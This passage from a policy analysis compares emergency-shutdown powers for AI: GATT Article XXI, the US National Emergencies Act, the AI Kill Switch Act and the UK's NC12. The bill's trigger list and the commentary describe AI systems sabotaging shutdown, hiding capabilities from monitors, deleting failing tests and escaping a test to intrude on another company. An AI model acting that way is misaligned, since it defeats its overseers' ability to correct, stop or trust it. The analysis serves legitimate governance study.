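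The sentence can be read in two ways. If "which it considers" applies to everything after it, a government decides both what is necessary and whether there is an emergency. If the phrase applies only to the word "necessary", outsiders can decide whether there is an emergency, and the government then chooses its response.

A WTO panel first ruled on the question in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian road and rail freight crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that it had invoked Article XXI and that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review the matter.

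The panel chose the narrower reading, reasoning that the three circumstances would limit nothing if each government could decide for itself whether they applied. It defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes did not count. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 met this definition, relying partly on a United Nations resolution that referred to armed conflict.

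The panel applied a much lighter test to the rest of the clause. A government may define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith and its measures are plausibly connected to them. Russia met this test and won the case. The ruling established that a panel may check whether an emergency exists, but the emergency in this case was obvious.

WTO panels ruled on the American position in December 2022, in disputes over the steel and aluminium tariffs that President Trump had imposed in 2018 on national-security grounds. The United States argued that Article XXI(b) forms a single clause, so that "which it considers" also covers the circumstances. The panels disagreed and found no emergency in international relations. The US government rejected the rulings, repeated that the WTO cannot review a country's security decisions, and appealed to the Appellate Body. That body had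 no members left because the United States had blocked new appointments for years, so the rulings never took effect.

The panels' reading of the text is more convincing, since the American reading makes the list pointless. The American argument is stronger as a prediction, because governments do not let trade judges settle questions of national security, and a reviewer that tries may lose its authority. But the 2019 panel showed that a law can let the official who has to act quickly choose the measures while someone else decides whether there was an emergency.

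### An emergency without a definition

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 authorises the president to declare a national emergency but does not define one. The president does not have to determine that any stated condition exists, so the Act itself contains no standard a court could use to judge the declaration.

Congress meant the National Emergencies Act to restrain presidents, after a Senate committee found in 1973 that four old emergencies were still in force, the earliest from 1933. The Act requires the president to publish each declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. Those statutes may have their own triggers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for example, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, but the president makes that finding too.

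Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a published notice. An expiry date does little to limit an emergency when the holder of the power also decides whether to renew it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later.

The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress may not use resolutions of this kind to overrule the executive, because they bypass the president's veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If he does, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

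This happened in 2019, when both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. The Senate vote was 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required. In 2023 Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution, but President Biden signed it and had already planned to end the emergency himself. The veto thus protects an American president's emergency powers from the legislature much as dissolution protected Hindenburg's, though it leaves Congress in place.

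On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one, that no vote followed the speech, and that Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers.

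The legal result does not depend on whether Sanders is right about the danger. The Act does not define "emergency", so the legal force of a declaration depends on the speaker's office. If President Trump had read out the same speech as a formal proclamation and named the statutes he meant to use, it would have had legal force with no better evidence.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would set a more detailed trigger for AI. It would give an override power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. Congressional records show that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, with Representative Moran as the only cosponsor.

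The Secretary would first help decide whom the power covers. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and the Secretary determines those prices. A "covered entity" runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A literal reading could leave out a model in its first year on sale, such as Fable 5, which earned nothing in 2025. A broader reading would count the company's revenue from all its large models. The Secretary would update both definitions by rule every year and could adopt either reading.

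The central clause applies if the Secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". This is the second most self-judging of the four wordings, and the bill does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their consent, and both serve the same president as the Secretary.

Lieu's bill requires the order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, without mentioning what the Secretary considers proportionate. The Secretary determines whether there is an emergency, but proportionality is a separate condition that a court could examine for itself. This is closer to the reverse of what the 2019 trade panel did, which was to review the emergency and leave the response largely to the government.

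Four kinds of occurrence count as covered incidents, provided that they happen outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or other structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
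- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

Only the second has a threshold of harm. The fourth, a loss-of-control scenario, is the broadest. The bill defines it as one in which the system pursues, outside testing, "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Because the bill introduces these examples with "including", they do not limit the definition.

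Ordinary failures could fit these words. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix code that fails a test and the agent deletes the test, it has arguably pursued a passing result instead of the working code its developer intended. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing malware has also given it a goal that neither developer nor operator wanted. A sensible Secretary would not shut down a model over a deleted test, and an order to do so would probably fail the proportionality requirement. But the trigger would be met, and the Secretary could choose which of many such incidents to treat as an emergency.

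State lawmakers have written a narrower definition. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as Perez quotes them. Neither statute authorises anyone to stop the model. Adding a similar condition to Lieu's third and fourth incidents would exclude the trivial cases, though the Secretary would then decide which increases in risk are material.

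The words "has occurred", however, limit the Secretary, who cannot act on a forecast, even an alarming one. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by testing the model, so their discovery would probably not have counted as a covered incident. A Chinese-linked group's suspected use of the bypass might have counted under a broad reading of "loss of control", but the Secretary would have had to determine that it happened. On this point the bill is stricter than the export rule that Lutnick used.

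This protection against false alarms could also cause real emergencies to be missed. If a system can disable a power grid but has not tried to, none of the four incidents has occurred. OpenAI's agents began their July intrusion during a test, so lawyers could argue over whether they attacked Hugging Face "outside" structured testing. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which suggests that the exemption ends once a system escapes. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

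### Appeals that return to the same Secretary

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to petition the same Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal. This prevents the department from delaying an answer for months, but the company may get no reasons for the refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days.

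The Secretary can penalize a company up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the company disobeys during the two days to petition and the five days to wait while the Secretary considers the petition, the penalties could reach $140 million. The same official determines that there is an incident, reconsiders that determination, and decides whether the company has broken the order.

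The Secretary must report to Congress on the determination, the measures ordered and the company concerned, but the bill sets no deadline. It also exempts the companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws. As a result, outsiders may know as little about the evidence as they did in June, though there are good reasons to keep details of an exploitable flaw secret.

Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for switching a system back on. He proposes that emergency orders should state their reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary, and name the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them. Automatic expiry would require the Secretary to justify keeping an order, instead of leaving the company to persuade someone to end it.

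Lieu's bill still improves on what happened in June. It lists the kinds of incident that justify an order, requires a proportionate response, makes the company notify users, and provides a direct route to court. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen 2026) criticizes proposals for kill switches for leaving it dangerously unclear who can activate them and when. H.R. 9917 is clear about who can, but when they can depends heavily on how the Secretary interprets "loss of control".

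### The British amendment NC12

British MPs had proposed a similar power a few weeks earlier. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) set out amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, sponsored by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven others, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The amendment would have let ministers make regulations empowering the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency".

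NC12 defines the emergency as a situation in which the Secretary of State "has reasonable grounds to believe" that the security or operation of an important network or information system has been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

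The minister would therefore need evidence that something had already gone wrong, but would not have to wait for the catastrophe. This balance is better than H.R. 9917's, because a deleted test could not meet the condition and the minister would not have to wait for ten deaths. The condition still would not cover the power-grid case above, in which nothing has yet gone wrong. NC12 also builds the evidence into the definition, so an emergency legally exists whenever there are reasonable grounds for the belief, even if the belief turns out to be false.

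Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report explaining why and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Unlike Article 48, NC12 would not let Parliament have the measures revoked, though a British government cannot stay in office for long without the confidence of the Commons.

Subsection (6) of NC12 lets officials close a data-centre operator's premises or turn off its systems if the operator fails, or may be about to fail, to meet duties such as installing shutdown equipment and running emergency exercises. After such enforcement, the Secretary of State must tell the operator of its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The amendment provides no matching right for an operator that obeys a shutdown order under subsection (1).

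Such an operator could still bring an ordinary claim for judicial review, since British courts can review ministers' decisions even when a statute doesn't expressly allow it. But it would lack the remedies that NC12 offers in the other case, including compensation on whatever terms the court thinks fit, so a company that cooperated would be worse off than one that did not. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a single cross-reference would fix it.

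NC12 sets no time limit on a shutdown either. Unlike H.R. 9917, it requires regulations on what must happen before a data centre resumes operations, including a report on the incident and steps to prevent another.

### What the British government did instead

The bill reached the House of Lords without a shutdown power of this kind, but the idea came up again there. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks. Three days later, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The government rejected the kill switch on 11 September, and the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK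 Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

That answer has some merit, because Britain relies on models that American and Chinese companies develop, and closing a British data centre would not stop a model that also runs abroad. But the objection is about how much an order could achieve, and a partial shutdown may still protect a hospital or an electricity network.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, took a different course in a written statement on 12 October. In the statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government was developing plans to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He was also considering how the bill could address loss-of-control risks, for instance by having near misses reported. The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is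 meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saw a larger grant of power. She argued that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. She also objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it. That objection is fair for a clause this broad. But inspection and testing are much milder than a shutdown, and they could provide the evidence that officials lacked, or did not share, in the Fable 5 dispute.

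The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Some peers had also tried to move decisions away from ministers. One amendment by Baroness Kidron would have brought small digital companies under the bill if the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute "determines" that they pose a disproportionate risk. H.R. 9917 uses the same verb, but the effect depends on who makes the determination. The Information Commission regulates these companies, so it would be deciding how far its own powers reach. The Institute tests AI models and does not regulate anyone, so its determination would not be self-judging.

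### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to halt anything: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other 33 either do not mention halting or mention it without legal force. The survey covers only what has already been enacted or adopted, so it leaves out H.R. 9917 and NC12, and Perez acknowledges that his list is probably incomplete.

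Most of the seven laws stop something other than a running system. California's, for example, makes a provider revoke a customer's licence if the customer removes the tool that labels AI-generated content. Three provide a way to stop a system in operation. One of them, the EU AI Act, gives that power to the company using the system and the people overseeing it. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but no public authority can press the stop button that the Act requires in high-risk systems.

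Korea and Vietnam let officials order a shutdown or suspension directly. Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". That trigger is close to a factual test, and the company may refuse for "good cause". No agency is in charge, though, and Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. In Vietnam, the authorities may require a suspension or recall "when necessary" after a serious incident, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

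The table compares the main triggers. The Korean entries follow Perez.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | On what standard | For how long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XXI(b) | The government taking the measure | "Considers necessary", in one of three listed circumstances | No limit | A WTO panel, though the United States denies that it can |
| US National Emergencies Act | The president | None stated | One year, renewable by the president | Congress, usually needing two-thirds of both chambers |
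| Export rule, section 744.22 | The Commerce Department | "Unacceptable risk" | "Until further notice" in the June order | The same department, on a licence application |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Homeland Security Secretary | "Determines" that an incident "has occurred" | No limit | The same Secretary; a federal appeals court |
| NC12 (UK amendment) | The Secretary of State | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | No limit, but conditions for resuming | Parliament by debate; the High Court for enforcement measures |
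| Korean Informatization Act | The head of any central agency | "To prevent imminent harm" to life or body | No rule on who may allow a restart | The recipient may refuse for "good cause" |

Perez also uses the phrase "self-judging trigger", but for a company that judges itself. Under the EU AI Act, a business using a high-risk system must suspend its use if the business has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used correctly. What counts as correct use depends on the developer's instructions, and the business has no independent way to discover other risks. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models likewise promise to withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, and each developer decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable.

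Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated company's own judgment. One is for the Korean shutdown power, and the other is for a temporary Vietnamese power over systems already running when the law took effect. Officials' other powers apply mainly after a company has broken a rule. An official must first discover the breach, and a model can be dangerous even when its developer complies with every rule.

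## Why holders of a power declare too often or too rarely

An official who decides for herself whether an emergency exists must also decide how sure to be before she acts. She cannot wait for certainty, so even a fair-minded official will sometimes order a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary. A simple decision-theory model separates these honest mistakes from the ones an official makes because declaring an emergency is good or bad for her personally.

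### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. Acting avoids a loss, L, if the emergency is real and causes a harm, C, if it is not, such as customers losing a service for no reason. The expected benefit of acting is pL and the expected harm is (1 − p)C. A neutral decider, who weighs only these two quantities, acts when the expected benefit is larger, which happens when p exceeds C/(L + C).

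Suppose L is 100 and C is 25. The threshold is 25/125, or 0.20, so a neutral decider acts whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds one in five. If she always acted at just over that probability, about four in five of her declarations would be false alarms. A false alarm therefore does not prove bad faith, or even bad judgment.

Now suppose the official gains b from having the power, whether or not the emergency is real. She needs less evidence to declare, and her threshold falls to (C − b)/(L + C). If she instead loses k by declaring, the threshold rises to (C + k)/(L + C).

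| Decider | Threshold | With L = 100 and C = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | C/(L + C) | 0.20 |
| Gains b = 15 by declaring | (C − b)/(L + C) | 0.08 |
| Loses k = 25 by declaring | (C + k)/(L + C) | 0.40 |

When p is 0.10, the official who gains from declaring orders a shutdown, even though the public's expected loss is 12.5. When p is 0.30, the official who loses by declaring does nothing, and the public misses an expected gain of 12.5. If the first official's gain, b, reached 25, she would declare on any evidence, however weak. If the second official's loss, k, reached 100, she would not declare even if she were certain of the emergency. An official whose b and k were equal would behave like a neutral one.

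### What a minister, an agency and an executive stand to gain or lose

A minister who declares an emergency may gain popularity. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog quotes the view that presidents' approval soars in a security crisis and that critics fall silent for fear of seeming unpatriotic. She may also gain power over a company with which she is already in dispute. But voters may blame her for the disruption. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that governments in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, supposedly because they thought declarations were unpopular. The same minister could therefore be too quick to declare an emergency one year and too reluctant the next.

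An agency that declares an emergency might gain staff, budget and authority, and protect itself from blame for a disaster it could have stopped. It could also face a lawsuit, lose the informal cooperation of the companies it oversees, or be embarrassed by having to shut down a model it had earlier cleared.

For a company executive, k usually dominates. Withdrawing a model cuts off its revenue and sends customers to competitors, while much of the harm she prevents would have fallen on other people. If she counts only a quarter of L, her threshold is 0.50 even without k. Withdrawing the model may earn her a reputation for caution, but a rule that leaves the decision to companies will probably still produce more misses than false alarms.

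For AI, these values are guesses. Better measurements exist for American disaster relief, where the president alone decides whether to declare a disaster and release federal money. In *Political Disaster*, the political scientist Andrew Reeves studied declarations from 1981 to 2004 and found that a highly competitive state could expect twice as many as an uncompetitive one. Reeves explained in Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, which describes an earlier version of the work, that need was still the best predictor and that politics mattered in marginal cases. The model implies the same pattern, since b changes the decision only when p lies between the two thresholds. However, Williamson (2017) concluded in a doctoral thesis that presidents do not consider a state's electoral value when they provide relief.

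Leaders can also respond too weakly to a real threat, which Pozen and Scheppele call "executive underreach" in *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise* (2020). Their main examples are Presidents Bolsonaro and Trump during Covid-19. They define underreach as a "willful failure to address a significant public problem" that the executive has the legal and practical means to address (quoted in Chicago Policy Review, *Executive Underreach in the Response to COVID-19*, 2021). The word "willful" excludes leaders who simply misjudged the threat.

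### Why better information does not remove the bias

Better evidence changes p, the estimated probability of an emergency, but not the threshold at which an official will act. If further testing lowers p from 0.30 to 0.12, a neutral decider would drop the order. An official with a threshold of 0.08 would still go ahead, and she could honestly say that she had read the test results. Good Authority's *Hurricanes can bring disaster. Presidents can help or not* points out that in disaster relief, the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses the damage, but its assessment does not bind the president.

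Good evidence still reduces the damage that bias does, because it moves p towards 0 or 1, where biased and neutral deciders usually agree. If the official with b = 15 knew there was no emergency, she would not declare one, since the loss of 25 would outweigh her gain of 15. But she also decides how much evidence to collect. When p is 0.30, a test that settled the question would be worth 17.5 to a neutral decider, who would avoid a loss of 25 in the 70% of cases without an emergency. It would be worth only 7 to the biased official, because her net loss from a false alarm is 10. She therefore has less reason to order the test or wait for its results.

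### Who may declare under the world's constitutions

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency rules, and most of these let one person declare an emergency. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that the head of state could do so in 59% of countries with such rules in 1950 (22 of 37) and 81% in 2017 (129 of 159). Over the same period, the share requiring someone else to approve the declaration rose from 44% to 56%. Dissolving parliament disabled the Reichstag's check in 1930, yet no emergency constitution adopted before 1950 expressly prohibited dissolution during an emergency, and only 15% did so by 2017.

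Bjørnskov and Voigt also scored each constitution on two scales. The first measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and which grounds are allowed. The second measures how much power the executive gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, censor the press or seize property. The second scale is a reasonable proxy for b. The first is a weaker proxy for k, because requiring approval makes declaring harder but also adds a second opinion. Both scales cover only constitutional texts, so they omit ordinary statutes such as the US National Emergencies Act.

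### What predicts a declaration

*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that, between 1985 and 2014, countries whose rules made it easier to declare an emergency declared more of them after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Their 2024 book chapter of the same name reported the same result. A government that fears for its survival may gain so much from declaring an emergency that procedural hurdles hardly matter, though the studies do not establish this.

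Covid-19 allowed a closer comparison, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few weeks. By 10 May 2020, 99 of them had declared an emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) followed 158 countries day by day and estimated what made a declaration more likely. The powers a government would gain were a strong predictor, but the ease of declaring was not.

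They concluded that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant", but in their own main results, more recorded infections also made a declaration significantly more likely. Both p and b seem to have mattered, as the model predicts.

Leaders who could already rule by decree had less to gain from declaring an emergency, and they did so less often. In democracies with weak decree powers, the probability of a declaration was 0.79. In democracies with strong decree powers, it was 0.60 where the constitution offered large emergency powers and 0.41 where it offered small ones. However, governments that declared an emergency were no more likely than others to arrest or obstruct journalists or restrict the media, so wanting the powers did not necessarily mean abusing them in this way.

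All of this evidence is observational, and countries with permissive constitutions may differ in other ways that affect how their leaders behave. Counting declarations also misses governments that get similar powers without declaring an emergency. India, for example, imposed a national lockdown by executive decree, and the Israel Democracy Institute describes the Indian government's wider use of presidential orders as undeclared rule by decree.

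These studies also don't measure false alarms, since someone would have to decide for each declaration whether the emergency was real. Unlawfulness is easier to establish. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely to break their constitutions. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were more common among democracies. It also found a higher risk where emergency rules were more permissive. But unlawfulness doesn't show that an alarm was false, because a government can break the rules in a real emergency or follow all of them in declaring a false one.

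### Emergencies and democratic decline

Repeated false alarms matter partly because emergency powers can do lasting harm. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a democracy with a 2% chance of eroding in a given year would have a 3.5% chance under a state of emergency.

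The measure of erosion comes from V-Dem, a research institute that collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts. Its data contain 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, according to Lührmann and Rooney in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They accounted for other influences, including economic development and inequality. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same years and number of countries but put the increase at 59%, so the exact size depends on choices in the analysis.

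An emergency may cause democratic decline by giving a leader the means to weaken opponents. But a leader who is already dismantling democracy will look for reasons to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt or an economic collapse could produce both the emergency and the decline. In Turkey, President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, then used it to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss over 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency powers plainly helped him, but nobody can observe what he would have done without them.

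The 2019 paper acknowledges the problem by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. There is some evidence that emergencies are a symptom: the science news service idw reports research showing that weak democracies, which were already weak when the virus arrived, declared pandemic emergencies more often than strong democracies or non-democracies.

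Natural disasters offer a better test of cause, because no leader chooses when an earthquake happens. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, uses data on nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021. It concludes that repeated disasters can cause democratic decline, mainly through emergency measures that prove hard to reverse. This makes it more plausible that emergency powers harm democracy, though disasters can also damage it by impoverishing and angering people. The evidence supports treating emergency powers as a risk to democracy, but not treating the 75% figure as the harm that a declaration causes. It also concerns national emergencies that suspend rights, and an order to switch off one AI model is much narrower.

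### The case for leaving the decision with the holder

Speed is the best argument for letting the holder decide. In the model, it succeeds when delay would do more harm than the official's bias. In any one decision, a bias of b = 15 cannot leave the public worse off by more than 15 on average, because the official declines to act whenever the expected public loss is larger than her own gain. Suppose that p is 0.50 and an outside check takes a day, after which acting can avoid only 40 of the original 100. Acting at once is worth 37.5, and acting a day later is worth 7.5. Unless the check turns up new evidence, the public is better off with the biased official. As with Article 48, this is a reason to let her act before a review but not to exempt her from one, especially as a needless shutdown does more harm each day it lasts.

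*Binding the Bound* (Weiss, 2021) surveyed all fifty American states and found that their emergency laws leave every substantive decision to governors, while legislatures can only end the emergency altogether. Weiss argues that the states gain agility at the expense of democratic legitimacy, a trade they have largely accepted.

Giving the executive more emergency powers does not reliably save lives. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people affected, national income and other factors. Deaths were higher where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. Based on a calculation from their main estimate, a country one standard deviation higher on the scale of emergency powers had about 16% more deaths.

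Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, and they treat the link between permissive emergency constitutions and worse disaster outcomes as causal. One of their own checks makes this less certain, because the link was no different when a government had actually declared an emergency, which is when the powers should matter most. Permissive constitutions may partly be a sign of governments that handle disasters badly for other reasons. Still, the study does not support the assumption that more executive power makes rescue more effective.

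Secret information is another reason to trust the holder, and one reason judges give for deferring to the executive. A minister may have intelligence about a hostile group, or details of a working exploit that would be dangerous to publish. An outside body without this would estimate p from worse evidence. But governments can give a few outsiders security clearance. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether an official acted on the evidence or on b.

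When one named person decides, people know whom to blame for a false alarm or a missed emergency. If several bodies share the decision, each may wait for another to act. But clear responsibility gives an official a reason to decide carefully only if people later learn what the official knew and whether the decision was right. People have not learned these things about Lutnick's June order.

### What the model leaves out

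The model treats an order as all or nothing. A six-hour suspension might have a C of 5, which would lower the neutral threshold to just under 0.05. A mild, short order therefore needs much less evidence than an indefinite one. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on L. An official who thinks a rogue AI system could cause a loss of 1,000 would act on a probability of about 0.024, even with nothing to gain personally, and would look badly biased to someone who puts the loss at 100. Because people disagree so widely about the dangers of AI, outsiders cannot infer b from a declaration alone.

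The official's estimate of p may be biased. She may sincerely overestimate the danger because she wants the power, and a rule against acting in bad faith would not restrain her then. Leaders can also change the true probability. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, based on 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments, argues that emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite crises.

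Finally, the model covers one decision, but officials make many, and other people adjust to them. After several false alarms, companies and the public may take the next warning less seriously. A developer that expects any worrying test result to end in a shutdown may run fewer tests or keep the results to itself. Amazon, whose call led to the June order, had no known obligation to report what it found.

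## Automatic technical indicators

Lawmakers could keep an official's personal interests from biasing the decision to shut down an AI system by making shutdown automatic once a chosen quantity, such as the number of deaths the system has caused, passes a fixed threshold. But the people writing the rule would still have to make several judgments, and the rule could be wrong in ways that an official would have noticed at the time.

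### From a measurement to a legal effect

American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, on the government site Investor.gov, sets out the current rules. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

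*Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reports that on 9 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the index fell by 7% within five minutes of the market opening. Trading stopped without anyone having to decide whether investors were panicking.

People had made that decision years earlier, when they chose what to measure and set the threshold. The SEC, which regulates American markets, says the thresholds until February 2013 were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index of 30 companies. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell by more than 9% during the day, much of it within minutes, without triggering a market-wide halt. The lower thresholds were adopted after that crash.

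An older version of the rule had the opposite fault and closed the market too easily. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a broker's guide, lists only one market-wide halt before 2020, on 27 October 1997. The thresholds were then set in Dow points, and share prices had risen so much that a 550-point fall, enough to close the market for the day, was only about 7%. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. A fixed threshold can become too strict or too lax as conditions change.

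For most AI indicators, the company that would lose money from a shutdown also takes the measurement. By contrast, thousands of buyers and sellers produce share prices in public, and no single company controls the index.

Even so, making the judgment early has an advantage. The people who chose 7% did not know which day it would matter or who would be in office, so they had little to gain from a wrong answer. This advantage disappears if drafters write a threshold with one developer in mind, because a number that only that developer exceeds is in effect a decision about that developer.

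### Size, capability and harm

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). Crossing this threshold does not halt the model's training or release, but the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may apply the same duties to models below the threshold.

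Size is the easiest of the three to measure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates thresholds for computing power as highly ready for use, meaning that no technical hurdles remain. It rates capability thresholds as medium because they still need significant work. A developer can also calculate the size of a training run before it begins.

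But a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A measure of training gives the same result for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though their safeguards are very different. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, a small model, could write the exploit code that featured in the June dispute. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago.

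The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current prices. As computing gets cheaper, that sum buys a larger training run. Unless the Secretary of Homeland Security adjusts the definition, the bill will exempt larger and larger models, which is probably the opposite of what its sponsors want.

Capability indicators measure what a model can do in tests. Many developers have adopted frontier safety policies, in which they promise particular precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares these policies with official rules. California and New York require large developers to publish such a policy. The EU's voluntary code calls for risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that no current model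 has reached, and an estimate of when a model will reach it.

These indicators can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but someone has to connect a test score to a danger. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework prescribes two sets of biology test questions to check for it. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of biology, but an expert has to judge which score means that an amateur could now make a pathogen.

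Harm indicators count damage that has already happened. One example is H.R. 9917's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million, which rarely produces a false alarm because ten deaths are unlikely to be reported in error. But it responds late, since nine people can die before it is reached, and investigators then have to establish that the AI system caused the deaths. Perez argues that existing law is weakest where this delay matters most, in cases of small harms that add up and catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record.

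### China's market halts and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

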